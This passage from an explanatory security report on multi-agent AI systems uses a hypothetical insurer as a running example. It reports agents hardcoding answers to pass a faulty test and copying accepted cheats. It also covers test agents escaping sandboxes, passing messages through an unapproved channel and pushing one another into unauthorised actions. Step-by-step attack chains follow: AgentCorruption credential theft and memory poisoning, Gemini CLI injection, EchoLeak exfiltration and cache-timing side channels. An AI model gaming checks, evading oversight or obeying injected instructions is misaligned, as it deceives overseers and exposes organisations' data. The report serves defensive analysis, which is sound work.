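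Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or reported the problem. A cheating agent might write a program that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

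Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In Vaid's tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The first cheats therefore count as an inherited failure under Yang and colleagues' test, since they occurred without any interaction.

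Whether agents then cheated depended on what they saw in a shared record of submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate comparison, a single accepted example raised cheating from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

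Vaid compares this to people who break a rule after seeing others get away with it. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation that fits the results, which is that the record gives agents a working program to copy. All 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's attempt, and 72 of 84 still copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A single agent that remembers its past work could therefore fall into much the same pattern, but in a team one agent's bad example can also reach all the others.

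In one experiment, catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

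Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

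Agents did not always keep cheating on new work. When they continued to a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results are weak evidence of how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

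The insurer could still have a similar problem. Suppose its software approves any claim with an assessor's reference number in the right field. One agent can't find the number, so it invents one, and the claim goes through. If other agents consult approved claims as examples, they may learn to invent numbers too. Checking the number against the assessors' own register would prevent the first approval. Removing rejected claims from the examples might prevent some of the copying, though Vaid leaves that remedy for future research.

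### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when agents broke out of their isolated test environments. They entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on very difficult tasks and had fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

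Most of these agents were supposed to work separately, but they found an unapproved way to leave each other messages through a service they all used. They then shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI concluded that this made them far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. It based that conclusion on a reconstruction of the incident. There was no matching run in which the agents could not communicate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

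The agents also took on each other's goals. One hesitated over an action that seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Others refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the group from transferring private data. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

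## What can an attacker reach through cloud roles and linked credentials?

Agents that run in the same cloud account can expose one another even if they never exchange a message. When the insurer's intake agent calls a model or saves a summary, it uses credentials that the cloud provider issues to the agent's code. An attacker who copies those credentials can directly send the cloud any command that the agent's execution role permits.

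### How running code gets its credentials

Developers once stored long-lived cloud keys in program files, where they often leaked. Cloud providers offered a safer method, the metadata service, which is available at a fixed internal address that only code on the same machine can reach. A program requests credentials from this service, receives a temporary set for the machine's role, and requests new ones when they expire.

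Amazon's AgentCore runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates the agent's code from that of other agents and customers. According to the security firm BeyondTrust, AgentCore takes on the agent's execution role and delivers temporary credentials to the microVM. The agent's code reads these credentials from the metadata service, and any other code that gets inside the microVM can read them too.

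The service trusts requests because of where they come from, so a program on the machine that fetches web addresses for outsiders can expose the credentials. An outsider supplies the service's internal address, and the program returns the credentials as if they were a web page. Li and colleagues tested this attack, known as request forgery, against A2A systems. In 2019 an attacker used it to steal role credentials from the American bank Capital One and copied data on about 100 million people.

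AWS introduced a hardened version of its metadata service later that year. A program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used to submit data, to get a session token, and must attach that token to every later request. This stops many forgeries because a tricked program can often only fetch an address and can't send the PUT request. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, a configuration check for AgentCore customers, describes the same procedure for microVMs.

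The procedure protects agents less well than ordinary programs. An agent can send both requests in turn if it has a shell tool, which runs typed commands, or a web tool that lets the model choose the type of request and its headers. It may do so when asked, whereas an attacker targeting an ordinary program also has to find a flaw that allows the forgery.

### AgentCorruption

A series of posts in Zenity Labs' *Security Research* shows how much an attacker can reach with one such request. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, calls the attack AgentCorruption and published the details on 8 October 2026, alongside a talk at a security conference in Toronto.

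1. The researchers built a simple AgentCore agent with a ready-made tool for web requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, describes how they asked it in the chat to fetch its metadata and send the result to their server. The agent complied. A version with a shell tool did too.
2. The result contained temporary credentials for the agent's execution role. The researchers copied them to their own computer and confirmed with AWS's identity service that they worked. From then on they used AWS's interfaces directly, without the agent, according to Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*.
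3. They listed the account's log groups, whose names revealed the identifiers of the other agents and their memory stores.
4. They used the role's remaining permissions to reach those agents.

The fourth step worked because the default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and AWS region (a geographic group of data centres).

| What the default role allowed | What the researchers did with it |
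|---|---|
| List log groups | Found every agent and memory store in the region |
| Read all container images (the packages that hold an agent's program) | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything else stored with it |
| Invoke any agent | Called internal agents that outsiders were never meant to reach |
| List users, sessions and events | Read private conversations |
| Create and delete events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memories |
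| Retrieve secrets and API keys | Obtained credentials for connected services |

The last permission can extend the attack beyond AWS. If one of the insurer's cloud agents queries the customer database on the insurer's own servers, the agent's key for that database may be among the secrets.

An attacker with permission to alter memories can continue the attack after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. The researchers wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to fetch a web address before every answer and follow the directions there. An attacker could then change the directions at that address at any time without touching the memory again. The role allowed the attacker to write to memory directly, whereas the attacks on shared memory described earlier required getting an agent to save the false note.

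The demonstration does not show how often the first step would work against a company's agent, because the researchers built the agent themselves and made their request openly. An agent with better instructions might refuse. The attack on the insurer's intake agent would also be less direct, because the attacker would hide the request in a claimant's letter.

Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the attack outside the research. That is only mildly reassuring, because some steps in such attacks are hard to detect. Security firm Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, which describes similar attacks, notes that downloading an image and reading an identifier from it look like legitimate activity.

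### The same problem two months earlier

AWS already knew about broad default roles when Zenity reported them. Unit 42 had told the company in November 2025 about roles created by the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent along with its memory store, image repository and execution role. In what Unit 42 called "Agent God Mode", the role's policy used wildcards (asterisks that stand for every resource of a kind) instead of naming the agent's own resources.

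Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and examined what that agent's role let the attacker access. The attacker could read another agent's memory only with the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. But the role also let the attacker download any container image in the account, including images unrelated to agents. The target agent's image contained a file with the identifier, so the attacker could download the image, find the identifier, and then read or poison the conversation history.

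The role could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which are sandboxes where agents execute programs. Each interpreter has its own execution role, so an agent with few permissions could use those of a more privileged interpreter, which would make the interpreter a confused deputy.

AWS replied that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation that they were meant for development and testing. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect excessive permissions, but AWS's statement is consistent with Unit 42's description of the roles.

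The dates reported by Unit 42 and Zenity show that AWS hardened the metadata service well before it narrowed the default role.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's broad roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can read their own credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 its clarifications |
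| 14 February 2026 | Newly deployed agents start with only the hardened metadata service |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity finds the default role unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the default role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

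By late September, the default role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's secrets store. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change. A new default usually applies only to roles created afterwards, so customers with older agents should check those agents' roles.

### Was it a vulnerability?

An AWS spokesperson described the behaviour as expected and documented, and AWS's documentation did warn that any code inside the microVM can retrieve the role's credentials. The company also points out that access to another account requires explicit authorisation, and says customers should follow least privilege.

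AWS does accept some AgentCore flaws as vulnerabilities. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes one in the service's managed harness. A logged-in user could write a request that made the harness run a tool directly, bypassing the model and the security controls around it. AWS listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to do anything.

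The two decisions are consistent because the harness did something AWS had not intended, whereas in AgentCorruption the metadata service and the role both worked as designed. But the argument from documentation is weaker for the default role, because AWS chose its permissions and customers who took the easiest route received them. The later restrictions suggest that AWS could have offered a narrower default earlier, though it might have been less convenient.

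### The model, the permissions and the isolation

AgentCorruption required a model that would fetch its own credentials and a role that gave access to everyone else's data. Cornelißen considers only the model's behavior new, since cloud teams have dealt with overbroad roles for years. The same prompt would have exposed only one agent if the role had been narrow.

Zenity also blames the platform's isolation, which is fair because anything in the microVM that could send a request could reach the metadata service. However, the researchers never breached the isolation between one agent's microVM and another's. They didn't need to, because the role gave them access through AWS's normal interfaces.

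Two flaws in AgentCore's Python software kit worked in much the same way but didn't require persuading a model. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust used a specially written package name to run commands in a code interpreter. AWS replaced a list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but the researchers bypassed that too, so AWS issued a second fix. The package name could come from a user, a file in an untrusted repository or something an agent had read. Again, the attack didn't break the microVM's isolation, and the damage depended on the interpreter's role, because an interpreter without one had no credentials to steal.

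In another AgentCore case, the isolation itself failed. The code interpreter has a sandbox mode meant to cut it off from the network, but Unit 42 found that code could still send data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, by hiding the data in the names it looked up. Narrower permissions would reduce what such code could read but would not close the channel.

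Giving each agent a narrow role does not isolate agents that share an execution environment. Code that enters through one agent may be able to interfere with the others without stealing any credentials. In July 2026 the security firm Varonis reported a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service agents, where agents in the same Google Cloud project shared one environment. Google would have to separate the environments, or customers would have to put agents that need to be isolated from each other in different projects.

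### Federated identity and the Gemini CLI case

An execution role normally grants access only within its own cloud account. Many agents also need to work with systems outside that account, and they commonly do so through federated identity, in which one system accepts proofs of identity issued by another.

Suppose a company runs automated jobs on GitHub, a service for storing and developing code, and these jobs need to use Google's cloud. GitHub issues each job a short-lived signed token stating which repository and workflow it belongs to. Google's cloud checks the signature and whether the token meets the company's conditions, then gives the job temporary credentials for a service account, Google's equivalent of a role, so the company doesn't have to store a Google password on GitHub. Programs on the insurer's own servers can get cloud credentials in a similar way, for example by presenting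 a SPIFFE certificate.

Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August 2026, describes how this arrangement allowed access to a Google Cloud project through a public bug report. The bug report was filed in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, where an automated workflow used the agent to sort incoming reports.

1. An attacker files a report containing an injected instruction.
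2. The agent reads it and runs a command on the machine that hosts the workflow. A list of permitted tools should have prevented this, but it didn't work properly.
3. The command reads a cloud credentials file stored there in plain text.
4. The attacker uses the file to log in to Google's cloud as the workflow's service account.
5. That account has permission to impersonate other service accounts, and through them the attacker gains Editor access, which allows changes to most of the project's resources.

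Google said the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI reports, so the demonstration did not reach the company's main systems. However, the setup script that created the excessive permission was also the one Google directed users to when they connected their own Gemini workflows to its cloud. A customer who followed the instructions could have had the same weakness in a project with more valuable contents.

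In this case, federation correctly confirmed that the request came from the right workflow in the right repository, because the attacker's command ran inside the genuine workflow. The credentials were short-lived, which limited how long a thief could use them, but taking over another service account doesn't take long.

### Integration tokens and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Many connections between companies' systems still use tokens that last for months or renew themselves. Anyone who holds one can usually use it from anywhere, and it keeps working until someone revokes it.

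Attackers exploited such tokens in August 2025. Drift, a customer-service chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records. Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those accounts between 8 and 18 August. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support messages, so the attackers searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Any credentials they found could give them access to unrelated clouds.

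Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, traced the thefts to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers had entered months earlier. From there they reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens without needing to fool the chatbot. Salesforce said the incident did not result from a vulnerability in its platform. It disabled the connection, and Salesloft revoked the tokens.

The case matters for agents because an agent that works across many services collects tokens of this kind. If the insurer buys an agent from an outside supplier and connects it to its email and claims records, a break-in at the supplier can expose that data even if the insurer's own agents resist every injected instruction. The identity company Okta reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

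### Stolen access to models

Even an agent with very few permissions usually has to call a model, so its credentials are worth stealing for model access alone. The cloud-security firm Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024 and calculated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

Thieves may also want to use a model through someone else's account because the provider's logs then connect the misuse to that customer. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to generate harmful images with its Azure OpenAI service and of selling the access to others.

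A gateway that forwards requests to several models holds the keys for all of them, so an attacker who takes control of the gateway can get every key. Zenity Labs reports that attackers are exploiting a known flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, to take control of the whole server from a low-privilege account.

### How far one compromise reaches among 20 agents

Suppose the insurer expands to 20 agents in one account and region. Each has a memory store, a container image and one secret for a connected service, making 60 items in all. If the agents share a role like AWS's old default, an attacker who steals one agent's credentials can reach all 60. If each agent has a role limited to its own resources, the attacker can reach only that agent's three items.

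The difference over time depends on how often attackers succeed. Let n be the number of agents and p the chance that an attacker compromises a particular agent in a year. If the compromises are independent, the average number of agents exposed is

shared role: n × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

separate roles: n × p

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one agent is compromised. If the agents share a role, one compromised agent is enough to expose them all. The following results are for 20 agents and a hypothetical p of 2%.

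| | One shared role | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 33% | 33% |
| Agents exposed when one is compromised | 20 | 1 |
| Average number of agents exposed in a year | 6.6 | 0.4 |

Separate roles reduce the average exposure by a factor of almost 17, although they don't make a compromise less likely. The benefit would be smaller if the same attack worked on many agents. If every successful attack compromised all 20 agents, the average would be 0.4 under either arrangement. But most of the insurer's agents don't interact with the public, so an attacker would find it harder to reach them all.

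The calculation counts only what the stolen credentials give direct access to. The intake agent must be able to call the orchestrator, which can call the records, payment and repair-price agents. An attacker with the intake agent's credentials could send the orchestrator false requests and so influence up to four other agents. The attacker could not read their memories or download their code, but might still obtain a payment. Preventing that depends on the limits on delegated authority discussed earlier.

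### Roles and accounts with less reach

Spcnet.it recommends giving each agent its own role, restricted to the resources it needs and unable to list or invoke other agents. Someone has to work out what each agent needs, and the starter toolkit created broad roles to spare developers that effort. AWS also advises that an execution role should have no greater privileges than the users who invoke the agent. Under this rule, a public chatbot's role can have very few privileges, because its users are strangers. The insurer's intake agent could nearly meet the rule if its role allowed it to add a new claim but not to open existing ones.

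With 20 roles to maintain, an engineer will eventually give one too many permissions. Separate accounts limit the effect of such a mistake, because AWS blocks access between accounts unless someone explicitly allows it. The insurer could put its five public-facing agents in one account, twelve internal agents in a second and three agents that handle payments in a third. A wildcard in a public agent's role would then expose five agents instead of 20, and none that handle payments. But every legitimate call between accounts needs its own permission, and an overly broad one would undo the separation.

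Software can check for some of these mistakes. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reports that Amazon uses a system called Greenlight to examine agents' access controls. Automated reasoning can prove that a set of policies never allows a particular action, such as a public agent reading a payment secret, but the insurer still has to decide which actions to forbid.

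### Protecting the metadata service

The insurer can't block the intake agent's access to the metadata service, because the agent's code needs the credentials from it to call the model. But the insurer can keep those credentials away from tools that run commands or open web pages by running these tools in a separate sandbox with no execution role. This follows BeyondTrust's advice to attach no role to code that doesn't need AWS.

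If the web tool has to stay in the same microVM, it should refuse internal addresses. It has to check the IP address after looking up the hostname, and again after every redirect, because a harmless-looking link can lead to an internal address. The hardened metadata service adds protection against tools that can only fetch pages, but neither measure stops an agent with an unrestricted shell.

The insurer can also make stolen credentials harder to use with a cloud policy that rejects requests from outside the company's network, much as Okta's restriction did. Such a policy would have stopped the AgentCorruption researchers from using the credentials on their own computer. An attacker would have to send every command through the compromised agent, which is slower and gives staff more chances to notice.

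Monitoring the prompts is less reliable. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* searches the logs for user prompts that mention the metadata service or ask for keys. It runs every ten minutes, but an attacker can copy credentials and start using them in seconds. Because the rule checks what the caller typed, it could also miss an instruction that the agent found in a letter or on a web page.

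### Stricter conditions for federated credentials

When agents must work across environments, short-lived federated credentials are safer than stored tokens if the conditions for issuing them are strict. A condition that accepts any job from the company's GitHub account lets every repository use the same cloud permissions. A stricter condition requires a specific repository, branch and workflow. For its own servers, the insurer can require the identity of a specific program, so that a compromised test server can't obtain the payment agent's credentials.

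Strict conditions would not have stopped the Gemini CLI attack, because the attacker's command came from the approved workflow. A job that reads text from strangers therefore needs a service account with almost no permissions. Sorting bug reports requires access to a model and perhaps the ability to choose a label from a fixed list, but not the right to impersonate other accounts. A second job that never reads the report can apply the label. An attacker who took over the first job could still run up a bill for the model, but a usage quota would limit it.

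## What is exposed when data goes from on-premises systems to a cloud model?

Narrow roles and strict credentials limit what an attacker can take from the insurer, but they don't affect the data the insurer itself sends out whenever its records agent queries the cloud model.

### The path of one question

Suppose the policyholder also hurt their neck in the collision, and a claims handler asks whether the policy covers physiotherapy. The answer depends on the policy and a doctor's letter, both stored on the insurer's own servers.

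| Point on the path | What happens | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Local database | The policy and the letter sit in storage | Database administrators and programs with database access |
| Retrieval | A search compares the question with an index of passages and returns the six closest | Also whoever runs the index, because it holds copies |
| Prompt assembly | The harness joins the instructions, the question and the passages into one text | Also anyone who can open the harness's logs |
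| Gateway | A service checks the request against the insurer's rules and forwards it | The gateway's operator, which may be an outside company |
| Encrypted link | The prompt crosses the network | Nobody on the route, although observers see its size and timing |
| Provider's servers | The model processes the prompt | The provider's software and staff with enough access, unless protected hardware keeps them out |
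| Caches and logs | The provider keeps processed text for reuse and may log prompts to investigate abuse | The same people, and anyone who breaks in while the copies exist |
| Return | The answer comes back, and the harness may save it in the claim file | The provider, the gateway's operator, the handler and everyone with access to the claim file |

The prompt contains much more than the handler's question. The search returns whole passages, and the doctor's letter may mention an illness unrelated to the neck. Agents add to the exposure because a model usually stores nothing between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. If the records agent needs ten calls, a passage retrieved before the first one goes to the provider ten times.

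### Passages the user may not read

The assistant's search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and it doesn't check the user's permissions unless a developer adds that step. The software usually builds the search index in advance, using an account that can read every document. If an employee asks how long neck injuries take to heal, the search may return a passage from a colleague's sick note, even though the personnel system wouldn't let that employee open the note. This makes the assistant a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

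To prevent this, the insurer can store each document's access list with its passages and search only the passages the handler may read. This filter has to run before any passages reach the model, because telling the model to keep some of them secret is a poor defence. It also has to check the handler's rights rather than the records agent's, which cover every customer.

Access lists copied into a search index go out of date. If an employee changes department on Monday and the index refreshes on Sunday, the old access lasts six more days. The search could instead check permissions for every passage in the original system, but this takes longer. If an agent writes a summary from ten files, only people who may read all ten should see it. The software can enforce this only if it recorded which files the agent used.

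### EchoLeak

Correct permission checks would not have stopped an attack through EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses an employee's email and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack from the account published by Aim Security, the firm that discovered it.

1. An attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. They read like an ordinary request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses them.
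2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Another filter should remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise this way of writing them.
4. The employee's software automatically requests the image in order to display it, and the request contains the confidential details.
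5. The software loads images only from approved domains. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetches the attacker's address.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though it only works if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

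Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from a production system. This overstates what happened, because EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that let attackers conceal inbox data in a link. The user had to click that link, but EchoLeak required no click.

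Copilot retrieved only documents the employee was allowed to read. The permission check covered what went into the prompt, but the data leaked through the output. The insurer therefore also needs a rule for output, such as showing no external images or links. A list of approved domains is weaker, because data can still leave through an approved service that forwards requests to any address.

The insurer could also avoid putting outside messages and internal documents in the same prompt. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications, but doing so excludes some relevant information. This is a serious drawback for a claims handler, since most of the evidence in a claim comes from outside.

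A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have seen no trace of it in its own network logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. An insurer that uses a managed cloud agent has the same gap in its logs and depends on the provider to restrict where the agent can send data.

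### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

Even if no instruction misdirects the answer, its encrypted traffic reveals something about its content. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text of a message but not its length, because encryption adds only a small constant to the size. Cloud models often stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as it is ready, so an observer on the network can infer token lengths from packet sizes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

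*Whisper Leak*, a study by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an observer could identify conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

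Each classifier's score is its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real traffic than in the experiment, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

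This projection rests on a small test. The published figures fit a test set with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among these corresponds to 4.27 in 10,000. If the classifier finds half of the target conversations, its precision is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

McDonald and Bar Or report exactly this figure for OpenAI's o1-mini and three other models. A projected precision of 100% means no false alarm occurred in about 2,340 tries. A single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision drastically. They advise reading the result conservatively, but they also expect attackers with more data to do better.

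McDonald and Bar Or collected all of this data before providers responded. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed response. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer a practical risk there with current techniques, but they work for Microsoft and are judging its fix.

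Sending tokens in groups of five or more also removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. The insurer's agents could turn streaming off entirely, since nobody is watching the words appear. An observer would still see the total length of the answer and how long it took.

Encrypted traffic can reveal what a team of agents is working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to five agents carry out ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5% of the time if the agents talked directly to each other and 78% if a central planner coordinated them.

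Padding would not fully solve this problem. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about sizes, the classifier could still identify the task from the timing of the calls in 54% to 59% of cases. But its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it had been trained on teams of agents connected in a different way. The conditions also favoured the observer, who knew the ten possible tasks in advance and could tell where each run began and ended. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server. Traffic from an insurer's gateway that mixes hundreds of requests would be harder to interpret.

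### Guessing another customer's prompt

Another leak comes from prompt caching, which providers use to save computing time. A model calculates intermediate values for each token in a prompt. The provider can store these values temporarily and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the response starts sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and measure how long the response takes to start. A short delay suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

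*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of about 5,000 random letters. Another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers checked whether its delay was shorter than for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers. Those seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, in both cases for a model that turns text into numbers for searching. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, and OpenAI fixed its leak before the paper came out.

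The attack can confirm a good guess at a prompt, but recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu, Li and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts word by word, because one wrong token ruins every later guess and the cache also stores each guess. They think a known template with blanks for personal details might be easier to attack. An insurer's claims prompts would follow that kind of template.

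Later tests show that a gateway can undo a provider's fix. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly. Fahey then sent requests through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers using its own accounts, so the providers treated all its users as one customer. At Groq, every request that should have been new for a second user came from the cache, as did 4.8% of such requests at OpenAI. At Fireworks, the delays revealed the sharing. The caches were separate again when users supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

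The insurer's own gateway could create the same problem if it used one account for the claims, personnel and legal departments. An employee in one department could then test guesses about another department's prompts. Giving each department its own organisation with the provider would prevent this if the provider separates caches by organisation.

Timing attacks on a model's KV cache, which use response delays to tell cached prompts from new ones, work less well when the server is busy. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured these delays on a live server. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker's score fell from 0.650 to 0.531 when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the test. Laboratory tests on a lightly used server can therefore overstate the danger, although an attacker can wait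 until traffic is low.

*Mirage* (2026) calls a ban on cache reuse between customers the most direct defence. Such a ban slows answers down, so some designs isolate only sensitive cache entries. Abu Bakar cites one of these, SafeKV, which reduced the added wait for the first token from 50.41% to 11.74% on one large model and stopped more than 94% of attacks on average.

### What the link protects, and for how long

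TLS protects a prompt only as far as the next machine that decrypts it, which may be the insurer's own firewall if it scans outgoing traffic. A private connection to the cloud lets fewer people record the traffic because it stays off the public internet, but the connection isn't necessarily encrypted, so the insurer still needs TLS.

Customer-held keys protect stored data. The provider encrypts files or logs with a key that the insurer controls, and the insurer can make them unreadable by withdrawing the key. These keys don't protect a prompt while the model is processing it, because an ordinary model server has to work on readable text.

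TLS also depends on mathematical problems being too hard for attackers to solve in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rest on different mathematics.

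Engineers designed those standards to withstand quantum computers, which could break some of today's encryption if they become powerful enough. The new findings add another reason to switch. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies had already said on 2 December that AI companies' discoveries affected some systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also support a faster switch.

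The move to post-quantum encryption is urgent because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already doing this, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026). The danger is greatest for information that has to stay secret for a long time, as the NSA noted in 2023 guidance. A doctor's letter may need protection for the patient's lifetime, whereas an access token that expires in five minutes is useless to someone who decrypts it in 2035.

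The insurer should therefore start with the links that carry medical and legal files. Both ends of each link, and any gateway or firewall between them, have to support the new standards. Switching to these standards can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, and it doesn't hide the packet sizes and timings that Whisper Leak used.

### Redaction

Sending less data reduces exposure at every point beyond the insurer's servers. Redaction software replaces names, addresses and policy numbers with placeholders before the prompt leaves. It keeps a table of the replacements on the insurer's servers and puts the real values back into the answer.

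Redaction has to catch nearly everything. Suppose the software recognises 98% of identifying details and its misses are independent. For a file with 20 such details, the chance that it catches them all is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67, or 67%

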